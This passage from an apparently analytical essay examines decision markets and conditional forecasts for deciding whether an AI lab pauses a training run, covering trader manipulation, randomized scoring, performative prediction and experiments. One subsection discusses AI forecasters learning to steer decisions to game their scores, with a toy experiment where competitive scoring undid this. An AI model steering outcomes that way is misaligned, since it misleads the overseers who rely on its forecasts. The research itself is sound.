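Hanson agrees that it would be a mistake to act on these prices. He blames the fact that news arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides, and he thinks organisers can usually avoid this. If the decision date is open, they can run a new market before each possible date and add waiting as a third option. A lab's markets might then cover "continue", "pause" and "decide next month". This works if no relevant news arrives between the close of trading and the decision. A lab could arrange that for the start of a run, but it is harder during training, when new measurements come in constantly and engineers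 can stop the run at any hour.

Another of his remedies is to make the market prices binding. If the lab in the example did this and ignored its test, "continue" would trade at 4.8 cents and "pause" at 2, which are the true averages. But the lab would lose the useful information from its test. Suppose a delay is as bad as two percentage points of harm. Pausing every time then gives a total of 2.0 + 2 = 4.0 points. Pausing only after a bad result gives 2.6 points of harm plus 0.26 × 2 for delay, or 3.1 in all. The lab does better with its private test and no market than with a binding market whose traders haven't seen the test result.

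Hanson would also let people trade who have the decision-maker's information. That helps only if the prices determine whether the lab pauses. If the lab keeps its own rule, an employee who has seen a bad result knows that the lab will pause and that the organiser will refund every bet on "continue", so she can't profit by raising the price of those bets from 1.5 cents to the correct 14.2 cents. Fradkin and Karger's idea of barring frontier-lab employees from public markets would exclude the traders this remedy depends on.

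In this example, following the prices does work if the test result is published before trading ends. After a bad result, traders would price "continue" at 14.2 cents and "pause" at 5.7. Abaluck's evaluators would read the lab's records, which would achieve nearly the same thing without publication. The less information a lab has that its forecasters lack, the closer their conditional forecasts come to causal ones.

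A market can stay biased even when its prices alone determine the decision. Suppose traders collectively know whether the model is safe, contracts pay $1 if no harm occurs, and everyone expects the market to choose "continue" exactly when the model is safe. If it is safe, "continue" trades at 99 cents. "Pause" is worth 99.5 cents but trades at 92, because traders take a pause as a sign of danger. The market therefore chooses "continue", as everyone expected. A trader who bids "pause" up to 95 cents gets her money back, because "pause" wasn't chosen, but loses the interest on it. Only someone with enough money to push the price above 99 cents can profit from correcting it. Whether such a bias lasts depends on how much money informed traders have, which theory can't settle.

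### When an honest correction earns nothing

Refunds also distort trading when the lab has no secrets at all. The distortion is easiest to see in a market that an organiser subsidises. The organiser displays a forecast, and a trader may replace it with her own. Once the outcome is known, she receives the difference between the score of her forecast and the score of the one she replaced. Under the quadratic score, a trader who moves the forecast from p to r when the true probability is q expects to gain

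(q − p)² − (q − r)².

Suppose the contracts now pay for a good outcome, and the lab takes the action with the higher price. "Pause" is correctly priced at 0.6. "Continue" is priced at 0.2, but one trader knows that it should be 0.5. If she corrects it to 0.5, "pause" still has the higher price, so the lab pauses, the organiser cancels her bet and she earns nothing. If she pushes "continue" to 0.61 instead, the lab continues and she expects to earn 0.3² − 0.11² = 0.078. The lab then has a 50% chance of a good outcome, when pausing would have given it 60%.

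Later traders have no reason to undo this. A trader who lowers "continue" from 0.61 to 0.5 makes "pause" the winner and voids her own bet. She can earn a little by lowering the price only to 0.605, but that still leaves the wrong action with the higher price.

The trader could profit even more by correcting "continue" to 0.5 and falsely lowering "pause" to 0.49. The lab would then continue, and she would collect the full 0.09 for her honest correction. She would lose nothing on the false forecast because the organiser cancels the "pause" market. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes this trick with a manager choosing between two developers. This lie is easier to reverse because the next trader earns 0.012 by restoring "pause" to 0.6, so it works best just before trading closes.

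These manipulations work only when a price is badly wrong. Pushing "continue" to 0.61 is profitable only if its price started below 0.39, because otherwise the trader loses more by overshooting than she gains from the correction. Such large mistakes should be less likely in a market where many informed traders have already been active. But traders have little reason to study an action that looks certain to be rejected, so large mistakes in its price are likely to survive.

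Othman and Sandholm first formalised the problem in 2010 and, as Chen and colleagues recount, proved that no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best policy for traders in a decision market that always picks the most promising action. A lone forecaster can also have a reason to misreport. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of q(1 − q), where q is the action's chance of success. This is 0.24 for an action with a 60% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. She would therefore prefer the lab to take the second action, because its failure is easy to predict. She can bring this about by reporting 5% for the better action and an honest 10% for the other.

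### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues found a scoring method under which forecasters do best by reporting honestly. The organiser draws the action at random, with probabilities that can strongly favour the best-looking one, and divides the score for the chosen action by its probability of being chosen. If "continue" has a 5% chance, its scores are multiplied by 20; at 1%, they are multiplied by 100. The multiplier exactly offsets the chance that the bet is void. An honest correction of "continue" from 0.2 to 0.5 then has an expected value of 0.09 however likely the lab is to continue, while pushing the price to 0.61 has an expected value of 0.078.

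The method also corrects for selection, as long as the draw depends only on the prices and the lab follows its result. In the coin games, the organiser would sometimes flip coin B even after learning that it always lands tails. The buyer's loss on those flips, suitably multiplied, would bring coin B's price back to 59 cents.

Chen and colleagues also proved that no scoring formula can make every trader strictly prefer to report honestly unless every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose two traders disagree about only one action, and the lab is certain not to take it. Any given report then earns both traders the same expected score, so they cannot each strictly prefer their own honest report.

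The organiser has to fund the multiplied payments. In the example, the correction to 0.5 earns 0.39 if the outcome is good and loses 0.21 if it is bad. If the action has a 5% chance of being chosen, these become a payment of 7.8 and a debt of 4.2. At 1%, they become a payment of 39 and a debt of 21. As the chance approaches zero, the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues therefore use the budget to set the minimum chance. If the largest payment before multiplication is 0.39 and the budget is 10, the action needs at least a 3.9% chance of being chosen.

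Ordinary traders don't want debts 100 times as large as the losses they would otherwise face. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, replace the scores with shares that traders buy outright. A share in "continue and good outcome" pays $20 if the lab had a 5% chance of continuing, does continue, and the outcome is good. Traders get no refunds, but they can lose only what they paid. This moves the risk to the organiser. In an example using Wang and Pfeiffer's numbers, a trader spends about 2 units to move the forecasts for two actions. If the action in which she holds more shares has a 5% chance of being chosen, the organiser could lose about 38 units. Under the scoring version, the organiser could lose 11 and the trader 29. Because traders can buy any number of shares, no initial deposit is sure to cover the organiser's losses. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside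 insurers could take on part of the liability.

For a training run, the cost in money is a smaller objection than the danger, because a lab that uses this method has to carry out some runs that are too dangerous according to its own market's forecasts. After a bad test in the earlier example, continuing adds 8.5 percentage points to the risk of harm, so a 5% chance of continuing adds about 0.4 points per decision on average. If the lab makes this decision every month after such results, there is a 46% chance that at least one of these runs goes ahead within a year. With a 1% chance of continuing each time, the figure is 11%.

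A lab that only pretended to accept this risk would gain nothing, because traders would see that the losing action had no real chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues call a manager's promise to hire the slower developer at random "simply not credible". A promise to continue a training run that might kill people is even less credible, and a regulator should not want a lab to keep it. Teschner et al., in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, add that always taking the favoured action gives better decisions where manipulation isn't a serious problem.

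However, the theorem applies only to the actions included in the market. A lab could first rule out the dangerous run, then use the market to choose between two tolerable options, such as a one-month pause with an outside audit and a three-month pause without one. Choosing between these at random would do little harm.

### Random pauses

Pausing a run that looks safe is much less dangerous than continuing one that doesn't. Hanson makes a similar observation about policy in general and suggests randomly rejecting perhaps 5% of the changes a decision market would accept. For a lab, this would mean pausing about one in twenty of the runs it was about to continue, chosen at random.

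Random pauses alone hardly change the prices. In the example, the lab would normally continue after the 74% of tests with good results, so random pauses would make up 3.7% of all cases and ordinary pauses 26%. The overall harm after a pause would fall from 5.7% to 5.1%, still far above the 1.5% for continuing. The contracts would also need to be conditional on the decision being random, a requirement that a commenter on Hanson's post asks about. A contract that stands only if the lab pauses at random would trade at 0.7 cents, since all of those models passed the test. Comparing this with the 1.5 cents for continuing correctly shows that a pause lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points for models the lab considers safe.

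That comparison helps a regulator who is considering stopping runs that a lab wants to continue. It doesn't measure the effect of continuing after a bad result, but a regulator who would never allow that doesn't need to know it. Random pauses can therefore measure the effect of an extra pause without anyone starting a dangerous run, provided the lab records before each draw what it would otherwise have done.

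Random pauses let traders profit from correcting an undervalued "pause", but not an undervalued "continue", and they don't remove the reward for manipulation. When "pause" has the higher price, "continue" has no chance of being taken, so Chen and colleagues' theorem applies. The trader who corrects "continue" from 0.2 to 0.5 still earns nothing, and if she pushes it to 0.61, she gets a worse run approved 95% of the time.

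When actions are rarely chosen at random, traders also need large stakes. In an older version of Hanson's idea, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to choose the policy. Traders look only at prices for those cases. Each action has a 1 in 72 chance of being chosen this way. A trader who finds a contract worth 60 cents selling at 50 expects to gain about 0.14 cents, but tying up 50 cents for a year at 4% interest costs her 2 cents. Few people will bother to correct the price unless the organiser multiplies the payments, as happens with Wang and Pfeiffer's shares.

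### Paying forecasters in other ways

Several proposals would let the lab always take the action that looks best. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats these proposals and random choice as interchangeable ways to separate what a forecaster is paid for from the action her advice leads to.

The simplest way to give a single adviser the right incentive is to pay her a share of the results. Oesterheld and Conitzer study payments of this kind as decision scoring rules. One example is the quadratic score with a bonus of 1 for a good outcome. If the recommended action has a true chance q of success, an honest adviser expects −q(1 − q) + q = q². That is 0.36 for an action with a 60% chance and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance, so she gains most by recommending the better action and reporting its true chance of success. The method doesn't carry over to a market that pays each trader for improving on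 the previous forecast, because the bonus is in both forecasts' scores and cancels out. It also requires the right definition of a good outcome, since an adviser with a share of the lab's profits would lean towards continuing.

Another possibility is to make forecasters compete. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters play a zero-sum game, and the decision-maker compares actions using the most favourable forecast anyone gives for each. Suppose two forecasters both know that "continue" has a 50% chance of success and "pause" 60%. If one claims 61% for "continue", the lab continues, but that forecaster expects to lose 0.11² = 0.012 to the honest rival. The paper proves that the best action is chosen in every equilibrium. But when forecasters sincerely disagree, whoever is most over-optimistic about a training run would determine whether it goes ahead.

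Markets without refunds solve a more practical problem, which is that refunds tie up money traders could use for other bets. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) revives Hanson's four claims: "continue, good", "continue, bad", "pause, good" and "pause, bad". With refunds, a trader who buys at 50 cents and sells at 75 can't withdraw her profit, because the organiser may have to cancel both trades. With four claims she can offset her position. In the post's example, a trader who has put in €75 gets all of it back before the decision and keeps claims worth €25 if the lab takes the action she bet on. But the price of "continue, good" divided by the total price of the two "continue" claims is still P(good | continue), with the same selection bias. The post also shows how to combine the claims into a bet equivalent to one with a refund. A manipulator could even do better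 than before by first buying cheap claims on "continue" and then pushing the lab to continue.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a market in which the decision-maker pays forecasters for predicting her private signal about an action. Since payment doesn't depend on what happens after the decision, she can always choose the best-looking action. If she has no signal, she can get one from an adviser who receives a share of her results, or from two people whom she rewards for agreeing with each other under rules that penalise blind agreement. In a simulation, after about five million rounds, three learning agents and a decision-maker settled on choices as good as those of an ideal reasoner with all their information.

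A lab's private test already provides a suitable signal. If there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, a forecaster should put the chance of a bad test result at 26%. If she has evidence that raises the chance of danger to 50%, she should forecast 50%. The lab can recover her estimate of the danger from any forecast f as (f − 0.1) ÷ 0.8, then combine it with the test result. It would still need another source for how much harm each action does to the world when the model is dangerous.

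The scheme assumes that the forecasters' evidence and the test result are independent given the truth about the model. This assumption fails if everyone relies on the same benchmark results. The scheme also assumes that the lab reports its test honestly and that nobody colludes. Even if all these assumptions hold, the payments reward forecasters only for predicting the test result. A forecaster who believes that a dangerous model will recognise the test and behave well would expect to earn the most by predicting a pass.

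## Theory: forecasts that change the decision or the outcome

A lab that acts on a forecast may make it wrong. If forecasters warn of serious harm and the lab pauses, the pause may prevent the harm and make the warning look mistaken. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this worry to a 1928 thesis in which Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. A performative forecast is called self-defeating if publishing it makes it false, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it true.

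Suppose a training run carries a 30% risk of serious harm if the lab continues and a 2% risk if it pauses. The lab has promised to pause whenever the published forecast of harm is above 10%. The forecast is unconditional, so it has to allow for what the lab will do. No published figure can be right, because the lab will pause if the figure is above 10%, making the risk 2%, and will otherwise continue, making the risk 30%. Better information about the model wouldn't help, because the forecasters in this example already know both risks exactly.

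A forecaster whose warning changes the outcome will have a misleading track record. If a forecaster publishes a 30% risk and this causes a pause that lowers the risk to 2%, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.098. A bystander who waits for the pause and then forecasts 2% has a better (lower) expected score of 0.020. A board that kept only the forecasters with the best scores would drop the one whose warning reduced the risk.

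### A gradual response

The contradiction comes from the sudden jump at 10%. Suppose instead that the chance of a pause rises evenly from 0 at a forecast of 5% to 1 at a forecast of 15%. A correct forecast f then has to satisfy

f = 0.30 − 0.28 × (f − 0.05) ÷ 0.10,

which gives 11.6%. At that forecast the lab pauses with a 66% chance, and 0.66 × 2% + 0.34 × 30% is again 11.6%. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point. One always exists if the risk changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Perdomo credits the economists Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani with proving this in 1954.

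Forecasters still have to find the fixed point, and a lab is unlikely to tell them exactly how its board would respond to each forecast. They could publish a figure, see what happens and revise it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this process for repeatedly retrained statistical models in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the outcomes it helps to produce, so retraining would leave it unchanged. For forecasts judged by squared error, their main theorem guarantees that repeated revision leads to a stable point if each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the risk by less than one percentage point.

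In the example, each extra percentage point in the published forecast lowers the risk by 2.8 points. A forecast of 12% produces a risk of 10.4%. If the forecasters then publish 10.4%, the risk rises to 14.9%, and publishing 14.9% lowers it to 2.3%. After that, the forecasts alternate between 30% and 2%. Perdomo and colleagues describe the same endless alternation in a toy example with a sharp threshold.

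A lab could make its response gradual enough for the forecasts to settle. If the chance of a pause rises linearly from 0% to 100% as the forecast risk rises from 0% to 40%, the forecasts settle at 17.6%. That forecast is correct, but the policy is poor because the lab pauses only 44% of the time and runs a 17.6% risk, when pausing every time would have cut the risk to 2%.

The theorem also assumes that the same forecast always produces the same distribution of outcomes. That may be reasonable for a bank that scores thousands of loan applicants. But a lab's next frontier training run involves a different model, different rivals and perhaps a different board, so what forecasters learned from the last run may not apply.

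Perdomo shows that forecasters can also handle sudden jumps by randomising. With the original 10% trigger, they could publish a figure just below 10% two times in seven and just above it five times in seven. Harm would then occur 10% of the time, matching the average forecast. But the lab would hear "about 10%" before every run, when the risk was 30% if the figure fell just below the trigger and 2% if it fell just above. Perdomo similarly warns that forecasts can pass every such test of accuracy and explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also takes many rounds. One algorithm he uses guarantees that after T rounds the average forecast and the average outcome differ by at most 1/√T, which is five percentage points after 400 rounds but 33 after nine. A lab may not carry out even nine frontier training runs before the decision that matters most.

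### Central banks and bank supervisors

Economists met the same problem when they considered tying policy to other people's forecasts. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) examined a central bank that sets policy by private inflation forecasts, whether from professional forecasters or from asset prices. They found that a strict rule of this kind is typically incompatible with an equilibrium in which people's expectations are rational.

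If a central bank always brought inflation back to 2%, forecasters who knew this would always predict 2%, and the bank couldn't learn from their forecasts what it needed to correct. A forecast trigger for pausing training would have the same defect if it worked perfectly. The lab would pause every dangerous run, so a correct forecast of harm would always be low, and the lab would have no warning to act on.

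Bernanke and Woodford also found that looser forecast-based rules are especially prone to having more than one equilibrium. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which several forecasts can each be correct. A newspaper's AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and readers respond to the prediction. In the example's formula, a forecast of 10% makes a bank run 10% likely, one of 60% makes it 60% likely, and one of 90% makes it 90% likely. Forecasts about an AI race could work similarly. If a respected group publishes a high probability that rivals will not pause, each lab has less reason to pause itself. The forecast may then prove accurate, even though a low one would have too.

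Bernanke and Woodford conclude that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy, although private forecasts may contain useful information. By the same reasoning, a lab needs to estimate what each of its actions would do, and an unconditional forecast of harm can't replace that estimate. The lab is in a weaker position than the bank because it doesn't have decades of regular data to build a model from.

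Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2010), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analyse a related problem for bank supervisors, company directors and others who use a firm's share price to decide whether to intervene. The price reflects the expected intervention, so it may reveal less about the firm's underlying trouble. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI model causes serious harm, whether or not the lab continues training it. A dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing serious harm if training continues and 2% if it stops, while a safe model has a 2% chance even if training continues. If traders know which kind it is and expect a regulator to stop only the dangerous one, the contract costs 2 cents in both cases, so the regulator can't tell from the price whether it needs to act.

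The price is useful only to a regulator whose own tests can rule out one of those readings. This fits the main finding of Bond and colleagues, that market information and the intervener's own information are complementary. In an earlier version of the work, Goldstein, Bond and Prescott wrote that proposals to supervise banks by market prices are feasible only if the market doesn't know far more than the regulator. Betting markets would therefore be most useful to a regulator that already has good access to the labs.

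Traders may also have less incentive to act on what they know when a government learns from the price, as Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*. For instance, a trader who discovers that a model is dangerous might buy harm contracts at 5 cents, expecting them to be worth 30. If her purchases raise the price enough that the regulator stops the run, the contracts will be worth 2 cents, and she will lose 3 cents on each one even though her warning was correct.

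### What conditioning on the action repairs

Conditional forecasts remove the contradiction in the opening example. Forecasters publish two figures, 30% if the lab continues and 2% if it pauses, and both remain correct whichever the lab chooses. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several emissions scenarios, because their forecasts may affect how much countries emit.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when conditioning a forecast on the action guarantees that a correct forecast exists. The forecast and the outcome must be independent once the action is known. If we know only which variables affect which others, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient for that guarantee. In practice, it means that the forecast influences harm only through the action, and that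 nothing hidden influences both the action and the harm.

The second part fails when the lab has private test results. In the previous section's example, the risk of harm after a pause was 5.7% if the lab paused only after a bad test result. If an alarming forecast makes the lab pause regardless of the result, some of the paused models will be safe, and the risk after a pause falls to 2.0%. The correct figure for "harm if the lab pauses" therefore depends on what the forecasters publish.

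The forecast can also change what happens within one branch. Suppose engineers read that the risk is 30% if the lab continues, and they add safeguards that cut it to 12%. If the forecasters then revise their figure to 12%, the engineers see no need for the extra work, and the risk returns to 30%. This is the original contradiction again, now within the "continue" branch. Forecasters can resolve it by describing the action more fully, giving one forecast for continuing with the safeguards and another for continuing without them.

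In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, a forecaster who gives a separate prediction for each restaurant can still influence what the diner orders there. The paper shows that a decision-maker can narrow the options by repeatedly comparing one half of those remaining with the other. A lab with a thousand detailed versions of its plan would need about ten such comparisons. But someone has to think of the relevant details first, and engineers may respond to a warning with a safeguard that nobody had listed.

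Rivals are harder to include because the lab doesn't control them. Competitors might take a published forecast that a new model would be dangerous as a sign that it would also be powerful, and speed up to match it. The risk from pausing could then rise from 2% before publication to 6% after it. Forecasters could give separate figures for a pause in which rivals speed up and one in which they don't, but the lab would still need the probability that they speed up, which publication changes. Showing the forecast only to the lab and its regulator would reduce this effect, but fewer outsiders could check the forecast.

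The forecast for the action the lab rejects also remains untested, and traders exploit this when an organiser voids their bets.

### Scores that reward steering

So far the forecasters have wanted to be correct. A forecaster who wants the best score may publish an incorrect forecast even when a correct one exists. In the example with the gradual response, publishing the correct 11.6% gives an expected Brier score of 0.102. Publishing 15% ensures a pause, which lowers the true risk to 2%, and gives a better score of 0.037. The 15% forecast scores better despite overstating the risk by 13 percentage points because the outcome of a paused run is much easier to predict. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, 11.6% is the stable forecast and 15% is the performatively optimal one, which has the best expected score once its effect on the outcome is included.

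Oesterheld and colleagues show that this conflict is the normal case. When they draw the world's response at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the forecaster's real belief, except possibly at the extremes of 0% and 100%. They also limit how large the error can be. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no outcome, the limit is

|forecast − true risk| ≤ s × |forecast − 50%|,

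where s is the most that the risk can move for each point of change in the forecast. Small responses can produce sizeable errors. Say that each extra point in the forecast prompts safeguards that lower the risk by 0.2 points, and that the honest forecast is 10%. The forecaster scores best by publishing 15.7%, which brings the true risk down to 8.9%. She is wrong by almost seven points, as much as the limit allows.

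The score rewards forecasters for predictable outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are good, so it doesn't necessarily encourage the exaggerated warnings that a lab might welcome for prompting more safeguards. With the bank-run formula, the newspaper's AI would score best by announcing that a run was certain, which would make a run 95% likely. *Joint Scoring Rules* mentions the worst case, in which people's deaths would improve the score because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

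For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such a rule penalizes misreports very unevenly. To keep the error below about 0.7 percentage points when a one-point change in the forecast can move the risk by one point, their formula makes the penalty for a small misreport about 130,000 times as large near 67% as near 50%. With three or more outcomes, such as no harm, limited harm and catastrophe, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

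Conditional questions don't remove the incentive to steer either. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail even when every conditional forecast has a stable correct answer. One of the two repairs they offer gives the forecaster a share of the results, as described in the previous section, and adds a bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between the best action and the next best, or the forecaster may steer to earn it. To set the bonus, the lab has to know roughly how much better one action is than the other, which is much of what it wanted to learn from the forecasts.

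The other repair is to score only the avoidable part of the error. If harm followed a fraction p of n runs on which the lab took the same action, and the forecast was f, the penalty is

(p − f)² − p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1).

The second term removes the effect of chance, so a correct forecaster gets zero on average, whether the outcome was easy or hard to predict. The formula requires at least two runs for each action, under the same forecast and comparable conditions. A lab deciding about one large run has at most one run for each action, but it could use the method for frequent events, such as minor security incidents.

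### Will AI forecasters steer?

The concern is more serious for AI forecasters because developers might train them directly to get good scores. *When Predictions Shape Reality* suggests that developers assess how strongly a model's predictions change their surroundings and how serious those changes are.

A forecast trigger would rank high on both dimensions of the matrix that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes, because the trigger is meant to stop dangerous training runs.

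Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to treat outcomes as given while it chooses its forecast. Training on questions that have already been resolved does this automatically, since no forecast can change the answer. They also find that a prediction market produces nearly honest forecasts if each trader has little influence on the price. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists several ways in which steering could arise anyway. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or it might learn to seek a good score on historical questions and then do the same where it can influence the answer. Competition could also select for steering. If a regulator repeatedly replaced its worst-scoring evaluators, those that nudged labs towards predictable actions would tend to remain, even if nobody had trained them to do so.

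The paper's remedy is the zero-sum scoring described in the previous section. A forecaster that makes the outcome easier to predict gains no advantage, because the others benefit equally. The paper proves that only this kind of scoring gives forecasters the right incentives, among methods that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

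In a simulated test with eight actions and eight outcomes, researchers deliberately trained models so that they could benefit from influencing the decision. Without competitive scoring, the models became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions improved early on and then became much worse. The decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competitive scoring prevented this and reversed the behaviour in models that had already learned to steer the decision. The experiment shows that competitive scoring can work in a toy setting, but it provides little evidence about whether today's forecasting models steer decisions.

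Competitive scoring suits a single lab better than most of these methods because it doesn't depend on repeating the same decision many times. Abaluck's plan to use evaluators from several developers would supply the competitors. However, the main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Evaluators that share training data may make the same mistakes, and competition gives them no reason to correct an error they all make. The questions would still have to be conditional, since competition can't produce a correct forecast where none exists.

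### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Lab employees know the most about a training run, but many also care whether it continues. Some own shares that would lose value in a pause, and some safety researchers want a pause regardless of the forecast. A scoring rule that ignores these interests can easily be too weak to elicit honest forecasts.

Suppose a lab asks an engineer how likely a half-trained model is to fail a test for dangerous abilities next month. The lab will run the test either way, but it will pause training until the test if she says more than 10%. She believes the chance is 12%. If the lab fines her $10,000 times the Brier score, saying 10% instead of 12% raises her expected fine by only $4. If a pause would take $50,000 off the value of her shares, she will say 10%. The lab would have to raise the multiplier to $125 million to make honesty worthwhile.

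Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes cancelling the forecaster's stake in the decision instead. The lab pays for accuracy and subtracts whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. It could pay this engineer an extra $50,000 if it pauses, so that her total depends only on her accuracy. A safety researcher who wants a pause would earn less if the lab paused. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty the forecaster's best policy must include such a correction.

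The correction requires the lab to know the size of the stake. The lab can look up an employee's shares, but it can only guess how much a pause is worth to someone who thinks the run could kill people. Boutilier shows that small mistakes about the stake leave only a limited incentive to lie. If the lab misjudges the stake by up to $10,000 and multiplies the Brier score by $1 million, an employee can profit from misreporting by up to 10 percentage points. He adds that such lies matter little because people tell them only near the trigger, where the decision-maker should be almost indifferent between the two actions. His argument is less reassuring when the trigger is 10%, since an employee who believes the risk is almost 20% could still profit by reporting 10%.

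Boutilier also assumes that everyone sees the outcome whatever the decision. His example is a mayor who asks for a weather forecast before choosing between a park and a banquet hall, and who will see whether it rains either way. The test on the half-trained model meets this condition, but harm from the finished model doesn't, because a lab that cancels the run never finds out what the model would have done. Where possible, Boutilier recommends asking people who have little stake in the decision or whose interests already agree with the decision-maker's, which may be the cheapest solution.

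Some employees can influence the outcome as well as the decision. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people, Alice and Bob, who can bet on a vote before casting the only two ballots. In a lab, they could be reviewers who decide whether a model is safe enough to release, each with some private evidence about it. A contract pays $1 if both approve, 50 cents if they disagree and nothing if both object. Alice trades first, and Bob may or may not trade after her.

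If Bob is likely enough to trade, he and Alice end up colluding without talking. Under the quadratic score, Alice moves the price from 50 to 75 cents if she thinks Bob's evidence is probably favourable. Bob can then earn 0.0625 by raising the price to $1 and voting to approve. He would earn the same by returning it to 50 cents and objecting, so he has no reason to make her lose, and Alice earns 0.1875. Both approve the model, whatever Bob's evidence showed. The final price matches the vote perfectly but provides almost no information about whether the model is safe.

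When Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict his honest vote, so her price becomes informative. But if she puts the chance that his evidence is favourable at 75%, collusion begins once he has about a 5% chance of trading. Chakraborty and Das chose two participants as a worst case, and one voter among thousands would have little power over the outcome. Decisions about frontier training runs, however, usually rest with a small group, so a lab using such a market would have to bar the decision-makers from trading, even though in a small safety team they may also be the people who know the model best.

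## Experiments with decision markets and their use in practice

Traders in a decision market can profit from misleading the decision-maker, but theory doesn't show how often they would do it, or how quickly other traders would correct the prices. Researchers have run a handful of experiments, and a few organisations have let market prices determine how they spend real money. Most of these trials involved small stakes and produced results within minutes or months, and hardly any measured whether decisions improved.

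### Lying about urns

The most direct test of the problem with voided bets is a pair of online experiments by Teschner et al. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and showed them two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black balls. An automated manager, whose goal was to draw a black ball, ran a betting market on each urn. The traders knew exactly what was in both urns, so an honest trader only had to move each price to its correct value. The researchers turned away nearly half the applicants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen displayed the expected payoff in each market. On average, manipulation paid about five times as much as honest trading.

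In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone for eight rounds in one of four versions, which differed in how the manager chose an urn.

| How the manager chose | Worse urn had the higher price | Manager drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% | Does not apply |
| At random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Usually the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

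When prices influenced the choice, the market ranked the urns in the wrong order about three or four percentage points more often. Traders could gain by lying in only half of the rounds, so the effect in those rounds was roughly twice as large. Most errors had nothing to do with manipulation. Even traders who knew the contents of both urns and had no reason to lie got the order wrong more than one time in six.

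Theorists recommend sometimes choosing at random to keep traders honest. In this experiment, random choice didn't reduce lying, and the manager drew from the worse urn 40% of the time. But the manager's choice was far more random than in the theory section's examples, which use chances of 1% or 5%, and Teschner et al. don't describe multiplying payments to make up for voided bets. Their result suggests that randomness alone doesn't make traders honest, but it is only weak evidence about the full method of Chen and colleagues.

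The second experiment put 186 people into pairs, so that each trader's partner could undo a false price. Prices were no less accurate when the manager followed them than when the manager chose at random, and Teschner et al. concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation. Their data are too noisy to establish that. In the first experiment, when people traded alone and could profit from lying, following the prices raised the combined pricing error by nearly 8 points compared with a random choice. With pairs, the estimated change was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0. The 95% confidence interval, about −10 to +9, includes an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

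The participants earned about $2.50 each for about 15 minutes. Teschner et al. write that even they felt tempted not to manipulate during their own trial runs, because investors are used to pushing a price towards what they believe. A lab employee whose shares would lose value in a pause has a stronger motive than these participants and more time to work out how to manipulate the market.

The American Civics Exchange, a market on political outcomes, originally froze trading once a month and awarded prizes based on the prices at that moment. In the first month, traders seeking prizes moved prices just before the deadline, too late for anyone to respond. The exchange then switched to a random, unannounced closing time, which a lab could easily copy.

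### Pushing prices in ordinary markets

In a market without refunds, a manipulator should expect to lose money, but someone with an outside interest in the price may accept the loss. Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested this in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006) by paying some traders in a laboratory market extra for a high price. The final prices were as accurate as they were without these payments, because the other traders allowed for the attempted manipulation when deciding which offers to accept.

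That finding rests on a variant of Plott and Sunder's 1988 market design, which is less reliable than people thought. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger repeat of their experiment found little evidence that prices combined what different traders knew, though prices did so in markets with a different mix of features. If a market already combines information poorly, manipulators can't reduce its accuracy as much. Teschner et al. also cite a later laboratory experiment in which manipulators succeeded and misled people who relied on the prices.

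The best evidence on manipulation from outside the laboratory comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). The experiment used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users create their own markets and trade in a play currency called mana, which at the time could be converted into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. For each market, the researchers chose at random whether to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or leave it alone.

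The pushes opened a ten-point gap between the markets they had raised and those they had lowered. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. Because the researchers assigned the pushes at random, news can't explain the difference. A second experiment, in markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

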